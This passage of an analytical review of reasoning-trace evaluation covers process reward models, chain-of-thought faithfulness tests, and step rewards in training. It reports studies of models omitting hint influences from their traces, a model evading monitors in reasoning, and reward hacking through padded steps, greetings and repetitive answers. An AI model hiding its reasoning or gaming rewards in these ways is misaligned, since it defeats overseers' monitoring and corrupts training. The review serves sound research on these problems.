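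On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the reflections didn't lead to the right answer. Both rates may be lower in ordinary use, because He and colleagues deliberately chose traces that were likely to contain errors.

A correction also needs checking, because a mistaken one such as "A quarter is 60; no, 80" looks just like D's. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) prompts a model to find phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me double check", work out for itself whether the previous step was wrong, and only then score the reflection.

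*OPERA* (2026) counts a step as a productive reflection only if it contains a word from a list of reflective words and raises the probability that the model gives to a reference response. It then applies the function tanh to the total, so the first few productive reflections count most, which discourages a model from padding its trace with more of them. If "no" is on the list and only gains count, this part of the reward is still higher for trace D than for trace A, which had nothing to correct.

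### Removing credit for repaired steps

*ProcessThinker* (2026) uses rollout labels as rewards. These labels give credit to a wrong step, such as "a quarter is 80", whenever a completion corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (January 2026) treats this credit as noise, on the grounds that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution.

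In one of the paper's examples, a solution factorizes 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime. A completion could still correct the error by factorizing 481 as 13 × 37. A reward model trained on rollout labels scored the false claim 88.9 out of 100.

Before the method counts the successful completions, a language model reads each one and decides whether it had to repair a flaw in the step under review. Completions that did are counted as failures for that step. In the tank example, three of eight completions succeeded after the slip. If all three succeeded by correcting the slip, the count falls to zero and the hard label changes from 1 to 0.

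The researchers used seven models to write the completions and compared the resulting labels with human ones from PRM800K. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the check raised the labels' F1 score (here a combination of precision and recall) by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the completions. About a third of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones.

To reduce the opposite kind of noise, in which sound steps get bad labels, the researchers trained a reward model on the corrected labels and had it score the training steps again. They replaced a label with the model's score when the two differed by more than a threshold. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1.

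On ProcessBench, the average score was 30.4 with the original rollout labels, 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training. The accuracies printed next to these scores imply that the middle figure should be about 47. Either way, the check for repairs accounts for at least half of the improvement. When the final model chose among eight solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter model, it was right 75.9% of the time, hardly better than a majority vote at 75.8%.

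This approach gives the right label for trace D, since the step that needed repair was false. It is less suitable for exploration. The judge's instructions count a "misleading direction" as a flaw, which could include a sensible guess that the solver tested and dropped. The paper also says the check tests whether a completion revises or negates the earlier step, and every proof by contradiction negates its opening supposition. A good judge would probably recognise that a supposition isn't a flaw, but the instructions don't mention suppositions.

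The check can also miss lucky errors. A completion that follows trace C repairs nothing, so the judge has to detect on its own that the 80 is false. If it misses this even once, the hard label stays at 1.

### Reward models for long, self-correcting traces

Reasoning models often write traces in which right and wrong steps alternate. Yang and colleagues tested whether existing reward models could handle such traces. They collected solutions that reached the right answer, some without errors and others with errors that the solver later corrected. The best of three models accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. The Math-Shepherd model accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones.

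They then had OpenAI's o1 label every step using two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right ("error cessation").

In one of their traces, a model has to find the second-fastest of five runners. One runner covers 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6, but in step 5 the model divides time by distance and gets 0.625. It uses that figure to rank the runners in steps 6 and 7. In step 8 it rechecks the calculations and repeats the mistake. It notices the mistake in step 9 and corrects the ranking. o1 gave steps 5 to 8 a score of 0 and all the others a 1. That seems fair overall, but step 6 also contains three correct calculations of other runners' speeds, which the single 0 doesn't reflect.

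Under these rules, the slip in trace D gets 0 and its correction gets 1, while the valid second step of trace B gets 0. But o1 is also given the correct answer, and under a separate rule the last step gets 1 if its answer matches. If trace C ended with an extra line, "So 120 litres are left", that line would get 1 even though it depends on two errors.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1.7 million of these labels. It scored an F1 of 82.8 on individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the best existing model, although o1 had also helped to label the test. They also compared their labels with rollout labels, and found that two different completers agreed on only 79% of steps, and on fewer as traces got longer.

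It's less clear how much the labels after the first error add. Yang and colleagues trained one model on full labels and another on labels that stopped at the first error, using extra traces to make up the number of labels. When choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, both models were right 79.2% of the time. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the model trained on full labels got seven right and the other got five, a difference too small to mean much. The main benefit of labelling past the first error may be that each trace supplies more labels.

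Many reasoning models write a long draft, in which they branch off and revise earlier assumptions, followed by a tidy final response. Most existing reward models have learned only from tidy responses. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several of these reward models to select 1,000 of 59,000 traces to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's selection scored 13.3% on the 2024 AIME and 67.8% on the 500 competition problems, slightly worse than the model trained on a random selection (16.7% and 68.4%).

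Their own reward model learns from three scores for each step in the draft:

- how similar the step is to the final response
- how sound a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, considers it
- how well it connects with the step before it

The reward model also learns from a score for the whole strategy. To produce this score, a language model extracts an outline of the solution, and another model tries to solve the problem by following it. Training on the traces that the reward model selected raised the scores to 40.0% and 84.8%, compared with 33.3% and 78.8% from training on 1,000 traces chosen by people.

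These results suggest that the scores are good for choosing training data, but similarity to the final response is a strange way to judge exploration. "A quarter is 80" closely resembles "a quarter is 60", while a reasonable approach that the solver abandoned may not resemble anything in the response. Zou and colleagues include the language model's judgment partly to avoid penalizing such steps too heavily.

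### Would Staffel excuse the slip?

The solver was wrong to think that a quarter of 240 is 80, but she might be excusable if she met Staffel's three conditions for a rational transitional attitude. Those conditions apply only if she was still working out the figure. On Staffel's 2019 view of belief, if she fully believed the figure, she had finished with that small question, so the ordinary standard applies. If she was only fairly confident and was about to check, her attitude was transitional.

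The first condition is easy to meet, since it is permissible to work out a quarter of 240 in one's head and then check the answer. The second condition, that the attitude should fit the evidence and how the reasoner has considered it, is harder to meet. Nothing about a quarter of 240 suggests 80, whereas Detective Fletcher's evidence did seem to incriminate Fred at first glance.

However, 80 is a third of 240, and the problem mentions a third a few words later. If the solver read that fraction by mistake, then 80 fits what she read, and she based it on that reading. Since Staffel tolerates flawed readings that the person has a chance to correct, this slip could pass. If the solver simply thought of 80 for no reason, it would fail both the second condition and the third, which requires proper basing.

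This excuse doesn't depend on whether the solver later corrects the slip. Suppose the solver of trace B, like the solver of D, read the wrong fraction and checks her work, but she misses the mistake. She was just as excusable as the solver of D when she wrote "a quarter is 80". The noise-aware method looks for a later repair as evidence that the step was wrong, but on Staffel's account a repair doesn't affect whether the solver is excused.

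### Where exploring ends

A judge can reasonably hold the solver to a claim once she starts to rely on it. "Try 100" is exploration, but "So 100 litres are left" is an error if she hasn't tested that number. Similarly, "*p* is even" is fine inside the proof about √2 but an error if she uses it afterwards. In each case the judge can fault the line that relies on the claim, not the earlier line that introduced it.

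Judged by its wording, "a quarter is 80" in trace D is an error, because the solver asserts it, and taking it back later doesn't turn it into a guess. But reasoning models don't always say when they are guessing, and a model that rechecks most of its figures may write "a quarter is 80" where a person would say "80?" A judge who is unsure can look at the next few words. In traces B and C the solver goes on to "leaving 160", which treats the 80 as settled, while in D she withdraws it before using it. The figure is false in all three traces, but it is clear only in B and C that the solver had stopped exploring.

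## Checking that the written steps produced the answer

Suppose a pupil copies "120 litres" from the back of the book and then writes trace A above it so that her teacher will see some working. Every line is true and follows from the one before, but she would have given the same answer whatever she had written. Her teacher can correctly mark every line as right and still learn nothing about how she got the answer.

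The same can happen with a language model, so a judge has to check both whether a step is correct as written and whether the answer depended on it. The pupil's "leaving 180" is correct, but her answer didn't depend on it. In trace C, "leaving 160" is false, and the answer did depend on it if the solver worked as the trace describes. A trace is faithful if its written steps reflect what produced the answer.

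Reading the written steps alone can't establish whether they produced the model's answer. A reader can cross out the faulty part of Kempe's proof and see that the rest no longer supports the theorem, but this only shows how the written argument depends on that part. To find out what a model's answer depended on, someone has to run the model again with something changed.

### Editing a step

The simplest experiment is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use two versions. In the first, they replace the whole reasoning trace with an ellipsis. If the model still gives the same answer, the trace wasn't contributing to it. In the second, they retrain the model to forget a single step, then ask the question again without any trace.

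Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, edit one step at a time:

1. They stop the trace after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record how probable the model then finds the answer it gave after the full trace.
2. They slightly change the numbers in the step and record that probability again.
3. They repeat both measurements after changing the numbers in all the earlier steps as well.

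The difference between the first two measurements shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. The difference between the other two shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without relying on them. The step's score is the average size of the two differences.

Here is an example with invented figures. A model writes trace A and adds a check: "Three quarters of two thirds is a half, and half of 240 is 120." With trace A intact, the model gives 120 a probability of 0.98 after the check and 0.97 after an altered check that ends in 123. With the numbers in trace A altered, the probability is 0.60 after the original check and 0.10 after the altered one. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26, so the model was using the check even though it didn't need it when trace A was intact. If both probabilities with the altered trace had been 0.10, the score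 would have been 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score that low "decorative".

On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work that looked like moments of insight. Decorative and influential steps alternated within the same trace. Nemotron did nearly as well when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had it answer from the rest, but its performance dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

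A low score can have several causes, though. The model may find the problem so easy that it doesn't need any working, and competition problems of this kind are no longer hard for the best models. A step can also fail the test because the model read it carefully, recognised the altered number as a slip and ignored it.

### Resampling from a step

Forcing an immediate answer is a poor way to test a plan, because a plan leads to an answer only through the steps that come after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model carry on writing. They go back to the point just before a sentence and have the model write the rest of the trace 100 times. They keep the completions that put something different in meaning in that place, and compare their answers with those of 100 completions that keep the original sentence. If *p*(*a*) is the share of the first group that gives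 answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) the share of the second, the sentence's importance is

sum over all answers *a* of *p*(*a*) × log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

The measure is 0 if the two groups give the same answers equally often. Suppose that half the completions without the sentence end in 120 and half in 100, while nine in ten of those with it end in 120 and the rest in 100. The measure is then about 0.51. Developers use similar rollouts to label steps, but this measure counts any shift in the answers, including a shift towards a wrong one.

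In one of their examples, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share of completions that reach 19 rises sharply. A researcher who had forced an answer at that point would have missed the sentence's effect, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

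Across 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important on average by the resampling measure than calculations and recalled facts. When Bogdan and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately, calculations were the most important. Both results can hold for the step "A quarter is 60, leaving 180". Altering the 60 may well change the answer. But if the model writes something else at that point, it will probably do the subtraction a sentence later, so resampling gives the step little importance.

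The 20 traces came from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that their methods don't yet deal properly with sentences the model could reach by several routes.

### Planting a hint

Neither of these experiments can reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. To look for one, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. When the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its trace.

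Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

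Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program counted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledging the hint, and three other models judged the rest.

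| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

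Nearly every trace influenced by the professor mentioned him, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on him openly. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then produce an argument for B. Whether that trace is faithful depends on how explicit one expects it to be about the professor's influence.

Sonnet's overall figures ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means very little unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used.

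Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. They argue that a trace compresses a computation spread across a whole network, so it may leave out an influence without misreporting the rest. In their experiments on three small models, the test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. But replacing some of those traces with an ellipsis changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, so the text had affected the answer. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the trace even when the trace never mentions the hint.

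Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and found that, for one model, the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged the professor's hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the other traces were merely incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 independent traces would include at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time, and someone who read a single trace would usually not see one.

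So a trace that omits a hint is incomplete, perhaps seriously, but its steps may still have helped produce the answer. Even a trace that mentions the hint could omit other influences. Because Young's hints pointed to wrong options, a careful judge had some chance of finding a bad step in the argument for them. If a hint points to the right option, every written step could be sound.

### Correct routes from invalid traces

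*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity of ordinary language by training small models from scratch on mazes. Each training example contains a maze, a log of the standard search algorithm A\* solving it, and the correct route. The log has a line for each cell that the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore and for each cell it finishes exploring. A program can replay the log a model generates line by line and reject it at the first illegal move, such as entering a wall, or if it leads to a different route from the one the model gives.

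The researchers also trained models on swapped logs, each belonging to some other maze. Here are the results on new mazes of the type used in training:

| Mazes | Logs in training | Correct routes | Valid logs among correct routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| With randomly placed walls | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
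| With randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper on the same experiments, finds "only a loose correlation" between valid logs and correct solutions. That understates the correlation in the second row, since one bad line makes a log invalid. The correlation is much weaker on unfamiliar problems. In another experiment, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct routes came with a valid log. Further training that rewarded only correct routes also weakened the correlation, at least for the mazes with random walls, where accuracy rose to 89.1% and the share of valid logs fell to 43.4%.

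More surprisingly, the model trained on swapped logs, which describe the wrong maze, found eight times as many correct routes as the model trained without logs. Writing text of the right form must have helped in some way other than by stating facts about the maze. This doesn't show that a model trained on matching logs ignores their content. To test that, someone would have to edit a log and check whether the route changes.

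### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read traces to catch misbehaviour, which works only if the traces are informative. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 safety overview of that model a substantial decrease in "monitorability" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in *Astra is Hard to Monitor*, explains that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decrease held across most output lengths.

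OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encouraged it to evade monitoring. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, and says the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The overview reports no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

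These results make it riskier to infer, from a trace with no suspicious steps, that nothing suspicious went on. They don't show that Astra's written mathematical steps played no part in producing its answers, because a trace can contain all the working that an answer depended on and still leave out information that matters for monitoring.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. The experts it quotes didn't necessarily think this had made Astra's traces harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

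### Does a model infer anything?

Even if editing a step changes the answer, the step may have influenced the answer without the model inferring anything from it. Similarly, the word "tank" may make someone think of an army without making her infer that there is one.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains the philosopher Paul Boghossian's view that a person who infers a conclusion must also take her premises to support it. On his view, this is why we can hold people responsible for reasoning badly. The person may be wrong about the support, and Boghossian denies that she needs to have a thought about her own thoughts. The solver of trace B meets the condition if he takes "leaving 160" to support 106.7. The pupil who copied her answer may see that her lines support 120, but she didn't infer 120 from them.

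Other accounts of inference require less. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think a basic inference needs only a rule built into the mind, even a bad one, that leads from one thought to another because of their structure. Cameron Buckner thinks judging a case by its similarity to earlier ones can be enough. He describes lions that have learned to hunt giraffes only when the giraffes are stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his view, a lioness who recognises such a situation is inferring, although she follows no formal rule.

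Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their test is what can change the transition from one thought to another. Repeated experience can weaken an association, but reasons can't. For example, someone who was sick after eating a certain fish will still feel queasy at its smell after learning that the fish was harmless. They compare the training of language models to this kind of conditioning. They argue that giving a model reasons in conversation isn't a counterexample, because its weights stay fixed during the conversation. On their view, the model therefore can't acquire a new belief, and it has to believe something to have it as a reason.

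That reply seems too quick. Ruth can reason from a running total that she will have forgotten by lunchtime, and it would be odd to deny that this is reasoning just because she never stored the total. A reasoning model's intermediate results are in its trace, and the editing experiments show that changing them sometimes changes the answer. This effect doesn't meet Boghossian's condition, but it looks more like responding to a premise than like queasiness.

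In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a more generous view, arguing that reasoning models' imitation of a person thinking aloud is itself a form of reasoning because the models gain information from their own text, try different paths and correct mistakes. They accept that this reasoning is brittle, since the models lack common sense and experience of the world. Their argument depends on models using what they write, and Zhao and colleagues' evidence suggests that models use some steps and not others.

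### Norms for believers and lines of text

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models, or whether the models are arational, like toasters. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A model trained only to predict text has no such states, because a false internal picture of the world isn't defective if it helps to predict the next word. But further training can reward truthfulness, and then some of the model's states may count as beliefs. If they do, the model shouldn't hold contradictory ones.

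They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. One asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the answers that mean yes, and of all those that mean no:

confidence in *p* = yes / (yes + no)

If the yes answers have a total probability of 0.6, the no answers 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.75, because evasive replies are excluded. Hofweber and colleagues apply this measure to beliefs held at one time and don't address reasoning, but a judge could ask the question partway through a trace. That might help with an ambiguous note like Fletcher's "Fred is innocent". They point out that it wouldn't help with a model that lies.

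There are three reasons to apply norms of belief to a model's steps: some models may have beliefs, their steps sometimes affect their answers, and treating them as believers may help people predict what they will do. But writing a line of text is not the same as believing it. The model may not hold the belief the line appears to express, and the line may have had no effect on the answer. The models trained on swapped logs wrote hundreds of lines about cells in a maze, and it would be strange to call them irrational because those lines described walls that weren't there.

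A step can be true or valid whether or not it helped produce the answer, because truth and validity don't depend on who wrote a sentence. "A quarter of 240 is 80" is false in a reasoning trace and in a textbook. A judge can also call a step reasonable, in the sense that a chess program's move can be a good one, if solvers who take similar steps tend to do well.

Staffel's pro tem rationality also requires the reasoner to have an attitude and base it properly. To apply this to a model, a judge would need to know that the model has the attitude, then edit or resample the earlier text to find out what the attitude is based on. Even a strong effect would show only that the earlier text made a difference, not that the model took it as a reason.

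## Using step verdicts as rewards in training

Marking "a quarter is 80" as wrong evaluates a step that a solver has already written. Using such verdicts as rewards also influences what the model writes next, because training makes highly scored steps more likely. A judge who is wrong about one step in twenty may be good enough for marking but is riskier as a source of rewards, since training also reinforces bad steps that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

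### Padding a trace with safe steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model earned 5 points for a right answer, and a process reward model gave each step up to 1 point. The trained model learned to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Much later in the trace, it wrote single words such as "ready" and "nothing", which still scored 0.12 and 0.13. The trace's total reward was 146.42, so the 5 points for a right answer made little difference to the total.

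The reward model's opinion of the early steps wasn't unreasonable, because "Find known numbers" is a harmless thing to write. The trouble came from adding the scores up. The invented rollout counts for the tank problem show why. The solver's chance of success is 0.75 at the start, 0.875 after a correct first step and 0.375 after "a quarter is 80". Suppose a solver writes five pointless unit conversions, each of which leaves the chance at 0.75, and then continues with trace B. Here is what each trace earns if the score for a step is the chance of success after it:

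| Trace | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Sum of advantages | Sum after clipping at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.875 | 0.875 | +0.25 | 0 |
| B: slip and wrong answer | 0.375 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.025 |
| B after five conversions | 4.125 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.025 |

If the developer adds up the step scores, the padded wrong solution receives more than twice the reward of the sound one. Padding can't raise the lowest score or the sum of advantages.

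The last column uses one of Gao and colleagues' remedies. It subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a step can lose reward but never gain any. Their other remedy gives each step its score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step nothing. The differences cancel, so the trace earns only its first step's score, however long it is. A solver could still raise the total for trace B from 0.375 to 0.75 by opening with a conversion, but a second conversion would add nothing.

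With rewards for answers alone, the model got 30.6% of a set of competition problems right. Adding the raw step scores reduced this to 11.2% early in training, and accuracy fell further after that. With both remedies, accuracy was 31.4%, less than one point higher than with answer rewards alone.

### The lowest score can be hacked too

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared using the sum of step scores in training with using their minimum. The scores came from a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels. With sums, training collapsed after 25 updates. The reward model scored sentences that planned a solution higher than the calculations that followed, so the model being trained learned to write plans without solving the problem.

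Cheng and colleagues then used the minimum step score, giving it to every step up to and including the worst one and giving later steps nothing. Training remained stable for more than 200 updates, but around update 270 the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These responses contained no mathematical errors, and the reward model scored them without information about whether more steps would follow. They saw this kind of reward hacking in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

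In another variant, the formula for comparing traces happened to penalize those with more steps. The model responded by putting its whole solution into one step, which defeats the purpose of judging steps. Someone reading a finished trace can divide it into steps by convention, but a model in training can change where the boundaries fall.

Advantages limit the reward a solver can get from padding, because they add up to the last estimate of success minus the first. But these estimates can be wrong. If a reward model raises its estimate whenever a step includes "This confirms our result", a solver can increase its reward by writing that sentence without having confirmed anything.

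### Answers only, steps only, or some of each

Rewarding only answers avoids these problems wherever a program can check the answer reliably. DeepSeek chose this for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and people can't label steps on the scale required.
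- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still thought such models were good at choosing between finished solutions and guiding a search. That is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because a model that has finished training can't learn to exploit the judge that ranks its solutions. Retraining the judge matters because the model's traces change as it learns, and *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed reward model often fails to keep up.

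But answer rewards can also teach a model a shortcut. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025), models had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other dishes. Half the problems lacked a necessary statement, so the right answer was "Unknown". After training with rewards for the answer alone, all three models said "Unknown" every time, which required no reasoning and was right only for the unanswerable half.

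Liu and colleagues tried many kinds of step reward to fix this. They divided traces at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language model, by matching intermediate values against known ones, and by using the model's own uncertainty. They also rewarded the answer and the working separately, and mixed the two rewards. None of these gave the models a useful signal. Even a plausible reward for the price problems was very different from one for their formal logic dataset.

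Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts did help. When all of a model's own attempts fail, they get equal rewards, and the worked solution gives training a better attempt to favour. Accuracy on the price problems rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. The result is discouraging for step rewards but narrow, because the largest model had only 3 billion parameters and both datasets were artificial. Liu and colleagues also give no figures for the trials that failed.

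Cheng and colleagues had better luck with real competition problems. They trained three models with rewards for answers, with the minimum of the step scores, and with step scores on every problem plus answer rewards on a tenth of them. These are the average scores on five sets of problems, for the best version saved during each run:

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Steps, plus some answers |
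|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for steps only in the last row, but the five scores average 48.3.)

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on answers alone, and needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Step scores can also be used on problems that have no answer key. Adding a few answer checks largely prevented the model from hacking the step scores, because an irrelevant output such as a birthday greeting never matches the key. The five-point gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of it comes from one contest set, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

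Answer checks can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such solutions.

### Counting steps only when the answer is right

A stricter combination ignores the step scores unless the answer is right. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends this for models that carry out long tasks, so that they don't get credit for intermediate actions that never lead to success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a design for code generation in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the program.

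Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, apply the idea to problems with images. They compare the result of each step with a reference solution for the same problem, using fixed rules and no learned judge. The total reward is

0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

"Answer" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. "Steps" is the share of the trace's steps whose results match the reference. "Format" is 1 if the trace has the required layout, and "consistency" is 1 if its last step agrees with the answer it reports. A wrong answer makes the step term 0. Padding the trace doesn't help, because a step that matches nothing lowers "steps" and each reference step can be matched only once.

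If trace A is the reference, with results 180 and 120, the tank traces would earn the following:

| Trace | Answer | Matching steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 of 2 | 1.21 |
| D, cut at "no" | Right | 2 of 3 | 0.93 |
| C | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.78 |
| "Three quarters of two thirds is a half. Half of 240 is 120." | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.78 |
| "A quarter is 60, leaving 180. A third of that is 50, leaving 130." | Wrong | 1 of 2 | 0.10 |
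| B | Wrong | 0 of 2 | 0.10 |

This is better than rewarding answers alone in one respect, since C now earns less than A. But a sound solution by another route earns the same as C. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that valid alternatives may get incomplete credit, and they don't claim that matching the reference proves a step is right. The last two rows show the drawback of the condition, since the solver who correctly reached 180 and then made a mistake earns no more than the one who went wrong immediately.

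The models scored an average of 4.0 percentage points higher after this training than before it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the training also included worked examples, answer rewards and practice at finding errors.

### Scoring steps against a rubric

Matching results won't work for medical reasoning, where a step might weigh a study or apply a guideline to a patient. In *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges each step against 15 yes-or-no criteria, which the researchers developed with clinicians. The criteria cover asking a clear clinical question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the conclusion. The researchers started with 26 criteria, then merged those that overlapped, rewrote those that seldom applied, and dropped those that nearly every trace met or nearly every trace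 failed, since these can't distinguish a good step from a bad one.

The judge scores each step by itself, and the training formula then compares that score with the scores of steps taken in similar situations to compute an advantage. The step scores count even when the final answer is wrong, but their advantage has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the advantage for the answer.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% across seven medical tests with these rewards and 41.0% with answer rewards alone. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% and 56.5%. Giving each whole trace a single rubric score hardly helped, with averages of 41.5% and 56.8%, so the benefit seems to come from attaching the verdict to the right step. Models that had first learned from a stronger model's worked solutions gained only about one or two points.

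The models' rubric scores also improved. For example, the smaller model's score for applying evidence rose from 20.6 to 38.8. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded those same criteria, and a model that had only learned to write what the judge scores highly would improve on them too. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because no rubric criterion refers to the right answer.

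### Does rewarding answers improve the steps?

Developers might not need step rewards if answer rewards already make the steps better. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they do. Their argument concerns training that gives every step of a trace the same credit. Let *p* be the share of traces with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. With enough traces in each group, the average credits are

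sound traces: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

flawed traces: −*p*(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound traces get positive credit on average and flawed ones get negative credit. For example, with *p* = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average credits are about +0.72 and −0.48. Training then makes sound reasoning more common without anyone checking the individual steps.

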